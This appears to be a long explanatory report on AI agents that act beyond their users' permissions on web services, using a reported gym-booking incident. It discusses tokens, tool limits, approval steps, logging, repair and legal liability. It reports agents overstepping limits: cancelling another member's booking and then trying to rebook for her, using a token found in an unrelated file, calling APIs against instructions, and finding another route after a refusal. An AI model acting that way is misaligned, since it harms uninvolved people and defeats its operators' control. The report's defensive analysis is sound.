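Small firms that can't afford all this work may not have to pay for it directly. A gym, for example, usually rents its booking software, so the provider pays for each repair and can spread the cost over all its customers. A provider with little money can start with operations that affect other people or can't be undone, and leave the calendar export for later.

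Courts don't necessarily expect perfection either. In 2026 Australia's Federal Court ordered FIIG Securities, a financial firm, to pay a A$2.5 million penalty after attackers took about 385 gigabytes of data. Mondaq's *Australian Securities And Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* says the court required protection proportionate to the firm's risks, not immunity from attack. The court also found that the penalties and repairs cost far more than adequate controls would have, according to National Law Review's *Australia- An AFS Licensee First*. The case is only a loose guide for a gym, because FIIG had many failings besides inadequate access controls and the duties at issue apply to holders of financial services licences.

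New checks can also break scripts that people rely on. An ownership check won't affect a member's script that downloads her own calendar, but a rule that refuses requests by default will block it if nobody put its endpoint on the list of allowed ones. The team can first log what the new rules would refuse, contact the people whose scripts appear in the log, and then start refusing. That would be too slow for a fault that lets one member cancel another's booking, but the team can fix such a fault at once because no legitimate script should need that ability.

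Unwritten rules are harder to enforce, because a developer can't enforce a decision that the business hasn't made. If the server refuses by default, a manager who tries to cancel a class at another branch will ask why she can't, and someone will have to decide whether to allow it. This will occasionally delay legitimate work, so the business should settle the rules for urgent actions, such as closing a class after an accident, in advance.

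### Hiding endpoints, blocking bots and limiting rates

Some owners would rather hide the back end from agents than repair it, for example by removing an endpoint from the documentation or replacing consecutive booking numbers with random ones. OWASP considers such masking generally insufficient on its own. Random identifiers may not have helped the gym, because its agent apparently got the removed member's identifier from the API itself.

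Bot blocking is meant to tell programs from people, but an agent working in a member's browser uses her login and internet connection, so its requests can look much like hers. The standard that Cornucopia reproduces also requires steps to take a realistic amount of time for a human. This would stop a script that finishes a purchase in a fraction of a second, but an agent often takes several seconds per step anyway. Stricter blocking could catch more agents, but also members' harmless scripts. Even then, a person could send the forbidden request by hand, and the back end would accept it.

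Limiting how many requests a caller may send doesn't help when one request does the damage, as in the gym and at Railway. In the version of the booking application that checks only the token, a member limited to 60 requests a minute could cancel the other 338 bookings in under six minutes. With a limit of five cancellations a day, that would take 68 days, giving staff time to notice, though the first five people would already have lost their places.

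## Giving an agent limits that hold

The person deploying an agent usually can't fix the services it will visit. Bird could not have added an ownership check to his gym's software. He could only have narrowed K, the set of requests his agent could compose. The software provider controlled A, the set of requests the back end accepted. Between them, the deployer and the service can set five main kinds of limit. A limit is generally stronger if it doesn't depend on the model following it, but a program still has to check each request against it.

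### Narrow tokens that expire

Many services use the OAuth standard to let outside programs act for a user. The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the service issues a token that carries them. The climbing centres might offer "read bookings", "make bookings" and "cancel bookings". If the back end checks each request against the token's scopes, an agent that has only "read bookings" can't cancel anything, whatever its model outputs.

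Scopes are often too coarse, because they name an action but not its details. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a bank can ask whether an agent may make transfers, but not whether it may send $100 to Bob. When they simulated requests with a changed amount or recipient, every one fell within the scope. A proposed extension to OAuth can include such details, but each request then needs its own permission.

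Their alternative, PAuth, has each server work out from the user's own words which requests to expect. Suppose the user types "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

1. Both banks receive the task, and a language model at each bank turns it into a short program.
2. From this program, Chase derives the one transfer it should receive, which goes to Citi and equals the Citi balance divided by four.
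3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi answers $400 and signs the answer, so the agent can't alter it.
4. The agent passes the signed answer to Chase with its transfer request. Chase accepts $100 to Citi, but asks the user about $101 or any other recipient.

On 100 fully worded tasks, PAuth allowed all the legitimate work and stopped all 634 altered requests. When 29 of the tasks were worded more vaguely, it had to consult the user. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the test tasks were favourable, and every service would have to run a language model, at a cost of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task. PAuth also checks only whether a request follows from what the user asked for. If a member typed "cancel booking 119", PAuth would allow the request, and only a separate ownership rule could stop it.

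Short expiry limits how long a lost or forgotten token is dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. The agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file, and the token would have been useless if it had expired. But expiry can't stop a harmful request that an agent sends while its token is still valid.

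A user's limits can also be lost when the system issues a token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a token that grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the token correctly and would still deliver to Bob. Separate tokens can also together permit more than the user allowed. If the user wants one item and the agent passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one, they can buy two. To prevent this, the helpers need a shared count, and each has to reserve the item before buying it.

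### Would a narrow token have saved the stranger's place?

An obvious response to the gym incident is that the agent should have had a token for its own user's bookings only. The climbing centres' application can test that idea. The member holds booking 118, and her agent tries to cancel a stranger's booking, number 119:

| What the token permits | What the back end compares with the token | Booking 119 |
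|---|---|---|
| Everything the member can do | Nothing, once it knows the token is genuine | Cancelled |
| Cancelling bookings | The operation | Cancelled |
| Cancelling booking 118 | The operation | Cancelled |
| Cancelling booking 118 | The operation and the booking number | Stays in place |
| Making bookings | The operation | Stays in place |

A token limited to booking 118 protects the stranger only if the back end checks that the request is for the booking named in the token. The gym's software reportedly didn't check the booking against the caller, so a narrower token would probably have changed nothing. Checking that the caller owns the booking would have been just as easy to program, and it would have protected members from every caller, not only from agents with narrow tokens.

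If the token excluded cancellation altogether, the back end would have to check the operation but wouldn't need to compare bookings. But then the agent couldn't cancel its own user's classes either.

### Recording both the user and the agent

Agents often log in as their users, so the service can't tell whether a member or her agent cancelled a class. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this impersonation with delegated access, where the token identifies both the user and the agent. In the process *AI Identity* (2026) describes, the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the service that issues tokens, which returns a new token with the two identities in separate fields. An earlier proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), also has the user sign the delegation and recommends an expiry time.

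The second identity lets the service apply rules that it otherwise couldn't, such as allowing a manager's agent to read the timetable but requiring the manager to cancel a whole class in person. The back end still has to enforce those rules and check the user's own rights. If it doesn't check the user's rights, it won't check the agent's either. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) builds its model around why this agent may take this action on this item for this user. In the gym's case there was no good reason, because Bird had no right over the other member's place that he could pass on to his agent.

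Work on these limits has produced more designs than evidence. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token format carries a verifiable record of each handover of work between agents. An agent can also bypass the limits entirely by using the member's password or her logged-in browser, and the service will then treat it as an ordinary member.

### A fixed set of tools

The deployer can replace the agent's shell and open network access with a few narrow tools. The runtime enforces this limit because it runs only the tools on its list. For example, a tool called `cancel_my_class` could take a date and time, look up the member's own bookings, and send the cancellation itself. The tool doesn't accept a booking number, so the agent can't send a request to cancel a stranger's booking, even if the back end would accept it. This is a better safeguard than a narrow token for someone who can't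 see the service's checks, because the token depends on those checks.

An agent with a fixed list of tools can't do anything those tools don't cover, which is largely why Bechard and colleagues' agents with such a list finished only about half as many tasks as those with a shell. One broad tool can also undo the restriction, as their script-storing tool did. A browser is also a broad tool if the agent can run code in the page.

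For agents that need a browser, *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits the HTTP requests that leave the browser. An extension checks each request against a policy, such as allowing the agent to check out on Amazon only if the total is below $50. Restricting navigation had proved unreliable, because an agent blocked from opening Hacker News directly could search for it on DuckDuckGo and click the result. To know what a request does, the extension relies on an "agent sitemap", a list that the website's developers are supposed to publish.

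The extension blocked the attacks in a benchmark where web pages contain malicious instructions, and it added 7.25% to 15% to response times. Language models chose and filled in the right policy for a task more than 94% of the time, so some tasks still get the wrong limits. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent acts only within web pages and can't use developer tools. An agent with a shell could send requests without going through the browser.

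### Approval before the action

An approval step holds back a tool call until a person approves it. The runtime or browser enforces the step, and the model can't skip it if every tool that changes something has to go through it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises designers and operators to decide which actions need approval rather than leaving that to the agent. This is sensible because an agent that treats a cancellation as a test may not ask. Approval matters most for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone else.

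A user would learn almost nothing from an approval prompt that shows only `cancelReservation` and 32 hexadecimal digits. "Cancel another member's place, which you will not be able to restore" would probably make most people stop. The program that displays the prompt should look up the item's owner and status itself instead of relying on the agent's description, and notify the user when it can't find them. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, so it might have asked permission to delete a staging volume and got it.

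The evidence that approval works is limited. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents overstepped somewhat less often when they consulted the user, but the simulated user was always available to answer.

Of the 100 tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, 44 needed at least three tool calls, and 26 of those needed at least five. A user who approved every call in those 44 tasks would make at least 184 decisions. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't check so many requests and will turn on automatic approval, though they didn't measure this.

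Asking less often can therefore protect people better. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls a week and one of them is harmful. A user who must approve all 100 but reads only one in five, at random, has a 20% chance of reading the harmful one. If the system asks only about the five calls that affect other people or can't be undone, and the harmful call is among them, the user may well read all five. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Permission to move Thursday's class to Friday could then cover both the cancellation and the new booking. Even a well-designed approval prompt causes delay, and a popular class may fill up while the agent waits for an answer.

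### Written instructions

A deployer can also tell the agent to "use only what an ordinary user could do", but only the model's tendency to follow instructions enforces this limit. Stating the limits reduced overstepping in Qu and colleagues' tests. However, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes called exposed APIs after Anthropic had told it to use only the screen, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

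The sentence is also ambiguous. An ordinary user could open the developer tools and send a request by hand, and an agent that works through the API may never see which buttons an ordinary user has. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. For a booking agent, these might be:

- Change only my own bookings.
- If the site has no button for something, stop and tell me.
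- Do not send a request that changes anything just to find out whether it works.
- If the site refuses a request, do not look for another way to get the same result.

Writing these rules takes almost no effort, and they cover what the gym's agent reportedly did. It is unclear how much they would help on a live booking site.

### MCP and WebMCP

Services are starting to build interfaces for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, which are provided by programs called MCP servers. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the version dated 28 July, makes authorization optional. A server that follows its rules must accept only tokens issued for that server, so a bank's server would reject an agent's calendar token.

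If a token lacks a necessary scope, the server should reply with a 403 that names the missing scope. The agent's software should normally respond by requesting a new token with more permissions, which the authorization server can ask the user to approve. This gives the agent an alternative to looking for a way around the refusal. But the new request should also include the earlier scopes, so an agent can accumulate permissions over a long task. The rules also leave each service to decide whether booking 119 belongs to the caller. If an MCP server reaches the booking API through one powerful account for all members, its requests may not identify the member they are for.

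WebMCP lets a web page offer its functions to an agent as tools inside the browser. The specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is a draft that is not on the path to becoming a formal web standard. Tiwari (2026) reported in *WebMCP in 2026* that, as of August, Chrome was running a public trial from version 149 through 156, Edge had the feature behind a setting, and Firefox and Safari had not committed to it.

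Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to label tools that only read data and to mark those with significant or irreversible effects as "consequential". The agent or the browser can then ask the user to confirm. These labels are hints, so they give no protection if the site leaves them out or the agent's software ignores them.

### The old endpoints stay open

A site can offer agents a safe `cancel_my_class` tool and remain as vulnerable as before. The site can't simply switch off the older endpoint, because its screens, mobile apps and members' scripts still use it. If the new interface adds a set of requests N, the back end accepts A ∪ N, which contains everything in A. If the old endpoint still checks only the token, all 338 forbidden cancellations are still possible.

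The new tools often call the old endpoints. In the sample code in Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents*, a tool called `bookSlot` takes a date, a time, a name and an email address and passes them to the site's booking API. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents*, a developer's blog post, explains that such a tool can usually send the same requests as the human interface, and that the server applies the same permission checks to them. This protects the site only if the server already has the right checks.

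A good agent interface should still reduce accidents, because an agent with a clear and convenient tool has less reason to study the site's traffic. It has more reason when the tool can't do what the user wants, for example because the class is full, so the old endpoint needs its own ownership check.

### Permissions that a site publishes

Sites could also publish their rules in a form that agents can read. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`. In it, a site can forbid agents to click certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour, or require human confirmation before they follow a link. The site can also write rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users.

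The proposal is modeled on `robots.txt`, the file that lists which pages search engines' crawlers should leave alone. Major search engines generally obey it, but bulk data scrapers often don't. Marro and colleagues deliberately leave enforcement out of their proposal so that small sites can use it. An agent's browser software can reliably block a forbidden click, but rules written in ordinary language work only if the model follows them, as with any other instruction. The rules about buttons also don't cover an agent that sends the request directly, and the proposed file encourages agents to use an API where one exists.

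Such a file could still help a cooperative agent by stating rules that a screen only implies. For example, the line "agents must not change other members' bookings" would have stated a rule that the gym's agent apparently either didn't know or ignored.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a stricter file, `agents.txt`, which the server would enforce based on the type of agent declared in the request. A site could set one policy for personal assistants and another for programs that collect training data. This works only if the server can verify the declared type. The proposal's example policies cover access, rate limits, page formats and login, but not who owns a booking.

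### Official advice for deployers

The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should start with limited permissions and extend them gradually, and agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The guidance also recommends checking permissions on every request. In one of its examples, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at startup, and an attacker uses the agent to reach account-management functions.

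Much of this advice is for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Another recommendation is to make an agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, which a gym member can't do. ASD's notice about the gym advises individuals to review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when it may deal with outside services or other users.

"Low-risk" is the hardest part of the advice to apply. Booking a pilates class would have seemed low-risk to almost anyone, and Bird had no way to see that the cancellation endpoint lacked a check. A deployer can judge the risk better by assuming that the service checks only the login and considering the worst request the agent's tools could send.

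## Noticing, undoing and answering for an unintended action

Some harmful requests will get past whatever limits the deployer sets. The service's operator has the best chance of noticing them, because the back end has the request, the caller's identity and the item's owner in one place.

### Comparing requests with what the page could send

An operator can look for edge paths by working out U, the set of requests the interface can produce, and flagging any request outside it. Guha, Krishnamurthi and Jim (2009), in *Using Static Analysis for Ajax Intrusion Detection*, built such a system for applications whose pages send requests in the background. Their program reads a page's code without running it and derives a model of how a browser running that code unaltered should interact with the server. A proxy in front of the server compares each request with the model and blocks those that don't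 fit.

In the climbing centres' application, the page requests payment before it shows a "Confirm" button. The proxy would block a confirmation from a member whose browser hasn't sent a payment request, because it wouldn't fit the model. But the proxy might not stop a member from cancelling a whole class. If members and staff load the same code, and it only hides the cancel button from members, the model also includes the staff's cancellation request, so the proxy would let it through.

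An attacker can try to imitate the expected requests, so Guha and colleagues insert random extra requests that an attack prepared in advance would lack. But an agent that studies the page's current traffic could see and repeat the extra requests.

Booking numbers are harder to handle because the page gets them from the server while it runs. The page's code shows that a cancellation contains a number but not which number, so a request to cancel the member's own booking 118 looks the same as one to cancel a stranger's booking 119. The server could tell them apart by recording which bookings it had shown this member with a "Cancel" button, but looking up the booking's owner is simpler.

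False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If the chain releases a new booking page at noon, a member who opened the old one at 11:55 keeps sending the old requests until she reloads it, and another member's phone app may be months out of date, so the operator needs a model for every version still in use. Members' own scripts, such as the one that fetches a calendar file every morning, don't follow any page.

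Suppose the back end receives 50,000 requests a day. Scripts and outdated apps send 2% of them, and these requests are harmless but don't match the model. One other request is harmful. The operator gets 1,001 alarms, 1,000 of them false. Giving scripts separate tokens, each with its own list of expected requests, would reduce the false alarms. Ignoring requests that only read data would also reduce them, but the operator would then miss leaks like OpenReview's.

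The comparison also misses forbidden requests that the interface can send. Instagram's fraudulent password resets went through Meta's own support tool, so they would have matched even a perfect model of that tool.

### What to write in the log

An operator can get more useful alarms by logging, for each request, the caller, the operation, the item and its owner, the item's status before and after, and the reply. If the token also identifies an agent, the log should record which one. The log shouldn't include the token itself, because anyone who read the log could then use the token.

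Suppose Fin is fourth on the waiting list for Thursday's class, behind Carla, Dev and Ela. He asks his agent whether he can move up, and the agent does much what the gym's agent reportedly did:

| Time | Caller | Operation | Whose place | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:40:05 | Fin | Read the waiting list | All four members' | 200 |
| 20:40:11 | Fin | Cancel a waiting-list place | Carla's | 200 |
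| 20:46:30 | Fin | Make a booking | Carla's | 403 |
| 20:46:34 | Fin | Join the waiting list | Carla's | 403 |

The second line is the clearest signal, because it shows that an ordinary member changed something that belongs to somebody else. If members can't share bookings, the log should contain no such lines, so even one points to a missing check.

Skipped steps leave traces too, such as a booking that became "confirmed" without a payment record. A search for these traces can run every few minutes without a model of the page.

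A run of refusals followed by a success can mean that a caller found a way around a rule, as when the back end refuses `DELETE` for a class and then accepts `PATCH`. Refusals alone mean little, since applications refused almost a third of the shell agent's attempts to change data in the tests by Bechard and colleagues. The operator should look for a success that affects the same item as the refusals, whether it came before or after them. In Fin's case the success came first, and the refusals followed when the agent tried to put Carla back, so an alarm triggered only by refusals followed by a success would have missed it.

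### Putting Carla back

Fin should stop his agent as soon as he reads its message, and he or the operator should cancel its token. If the agent was using his ordinary login, this will also log him out, but that is a minor inconvenience. He shouldn't ask the agent to repair the damage. Bird understandably did, and the agent tried to book and rejoin for the removed member, making more requests that it had no right to make. The operator should save the log before routine deletion removes it. Every other member can still use the flaw after one token is cancelled, so if adding the ownership check takes more than a few minutes, the operator should switch off cancellation for the waiting list in the meantime.

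The next job is to restore the data. The waiting list orders members by the time they joined, so if Carla joins again, she gets a new time and goes to the back. If each of the 12 people with places has a 10% chance of cancelling, independently of the others, the chances of getting into the class are:

| Member | Before the removal | After Carla rejoins at the back |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 72% | 3% |
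| Dev | 34% | 72% |
| Ela | 11% | 34% |
| Fin | 3% | 11% |

Carla loses nearly all of her chance, and the three members behind her benefit, including two who had nothing to do with it. To undo this, staff have to restore her old record with its original joining time. If the application uses soft deletes, the record is still there. Otherwise, staff can take the joining time from a backup or the log. Fin then returns to fourth place without anyone having to penalise him.

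If somebody cancelled at 21:00, Dev may already have Carla's place. Taking it away would harm Dev, who also did nothing wrong. The centre could let in a thirteenth person if the room is big enough, or give Carla a place in the next class. Somebody has to choose, and Carla should have a say.

Someone must therefore tell Carla, and it should be the centre, because it has her address and Fin has only her identifier. The message should say that another member's software removed her from the waiting list at 20:40, and explain what staff have restored, what the software could see about her, and whom she can contact. It needn't name Fin. Australia's data breach law generally requires notice when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and losing a place on a waiting list probably falls below that threshold. Carla still needs to know, because she may have made other plans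 when her name disappeared.

Fin should also report the flaw to the software provider, including the time, the operation and both identifiers so that its developers can find the request. To reproduce the flaw, they can use two test accounts. After adding the check, they should search the log for every earlier cancellation where the caller wasn't the owner, since Carla may not be the first person affected. IBTimes UK writes that the real gym's software now has one fewer weakness, but the provider hasn't announced a fix.

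### Who may have to answer for it

In a criminal case, the state seeks to punish someone and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, a person who suffered harm or a breach of contract asks for money or a court order, and usually has to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. One event can lead to both kinds of case, and a person who committed no crime may still owe compensation.

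The agent can't be a defendant in either. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the Australian firm Thomsons, put it this way, as The Next Web reports: "Only a legal person can be liable at law." He named four candidates, and each has something to answer for and something to say in defence:

| Who | Why they might be responsible | What they could reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Started the agent, gave it the goal and gained from the result | Never asked for the cancellation and didn't know about it |
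| The developer of the agent software | Let the model change things without asking | The user chose the tools and could have required approval |
| The developer of the model | May know from its own tests that the model oversteps | Did not build the agent software or choose the task |
| The operator of the service | Left out the check | Was itself the target of a request it never meant to allow |

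The model developer's reply is somewhat persuasive in the gym case, since OpenClaw isn't an Anthropic product. The last row can cover both the gym, which deals with the members, and the company that supplies its software.

Delaney, a lawyer, thinks current law might already apply to reckless individuals and to businesses whose services are defective. Much would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. He called this an unknown area of liability in Australia, and courts there have yet to rule on it. A dispute over a single pilates class may never reach them, because the loss is far smaller than the cost of suing.

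### Knowledge in Australia's Criminal Code

The wording of Australia's computer offences is settled, though nobody has tested it on agents. Under section 476.2 of the Criminal Code, as the *Cybercrime Act 2001* introduced it, a change to data is unauthorised if the person who causes it isn't entitled to do so. A person causes the change if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. Someone who gives an agent a login and a goal might well meet that test, even if they didn't choose the request that made the change.

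Knowledge is harder to prove. Section 477.2, which Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Modification Of Data To Cause Impairment* reproduces in part, requires that the person knew the modification was unauthorised and was reckless about whether it would impair, for example, access to data. Because recklessness is enough only for the impairment, a user who merely suspected that the agent might do something improper wouldn't have the required knowledge. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

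Section 478.1 covers restricted data (data behind an access control system) and carries up to two years in prison. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Logging into Another Person’s Social Media Account* says the prosecution must prove that the person intentionally caused the access or change and knew it was unauthorised, and that the data was restricted. In a case like the gym's, a defence lawyer could dispute that the data was restricted, because the waiting list was behind a login but the back end let any member cancel anyone's place.

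A third offence, section 477.3, covers attacks that block communication with a computer, such as flooding a server with messages. It has little to do with one cancelled reservation. It also requires knowledge, according to Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*. State law may also apply. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, places the gym in Melbourne, in the state of Victoria, which has its own restricted-data offence. That offence also requires knowledge, according to Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data*.

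By his own account, Bird didn't know about the cancellation until the agent told him. IBTimes UK reports no charges and suggests that any knowledge was in the program. But Bird then learned from the agent's message that the software didn't check who was cancelling. If he had replied by asking the agent to remove the two people still ahead of him, a prosecutor would have had written evidence of his knowledge and intention.

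### When an American server hands data over unasked

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer crime law in the United States, punishes people who obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding their authorized access. It also lets victims sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the database was open to him and his motive didn't change that. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

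The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract or written policy can too. If only a technical barrier counts, the gate is up when a back end returns a stranger's invoice to any logged-in customer. If a contract or policy also counts, the invoice may be off limits even though the server would send it. Lawyers can therefore argue either side in most cases where an ownership check is missing.

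An earlier prosecution came close to settling the matter. In 2010 an AT&T server gave out an iPad owner's email address, without requiring a password, to anyone who put the tablet's identification number in a web address. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Andrew Auernheimer passed them to a journalist. The OpenReview leak worked in much the same way.

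A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. In a footnote about New Jersey law, the judges said nobody had shown that the program got past a password or a barrier in the code. Their decision didn't depend on that footnote, so the case didn't establish that people may take any data a server returns. Auernheimer had spent about a year in prison by the time he won, which is a reason not to use a script or an agent to test whether this is legal.

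Both cases concern reading data. A deletion like the one at the gym would more naturally come under the CFAA's separate provisions on damaging data.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity is about who is responsible when an agent acts in its user's account. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

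On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered a temporary ban. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because Amazon hadn't given it, whether or not the customers had. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the technical facts behind the decision. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They added that any doubt about a criminal statute should count against liability,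 particularly as Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

The decision binds trial courts in those states, but it is narrow. The judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to succeed, and said they weren't creating a new legal regime for agents. The result could be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts websites from there. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit, though this advice is not part of the ruling. The Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued in a brief that the decision left unclear when an agent's operator must answer for the agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court let its decision stand on 10 September,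 as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. The next day, it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as a turn from hacking law to contract law. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about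 Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

The case offers little guidance on strangers' bookings, because Comet's users were shopping in their own accounts. Its reasoning could still matter to someone like Fin in the western United States, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, he is also the obvious person to accuse. However, a prosecutor would have to show that he acted intentionally.

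A civil claim for breach of contract usually doesn't require intent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling, but the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on the same page, asks how it affects Perplexity's users. He points to a footnote in which the court says Amazon can still regulate access through its user terms of service. Goldman worries that if websites rely on such terms more aggressively, people could unintentionally face serious legal exposure just by not checking whether each site allowed their visit.
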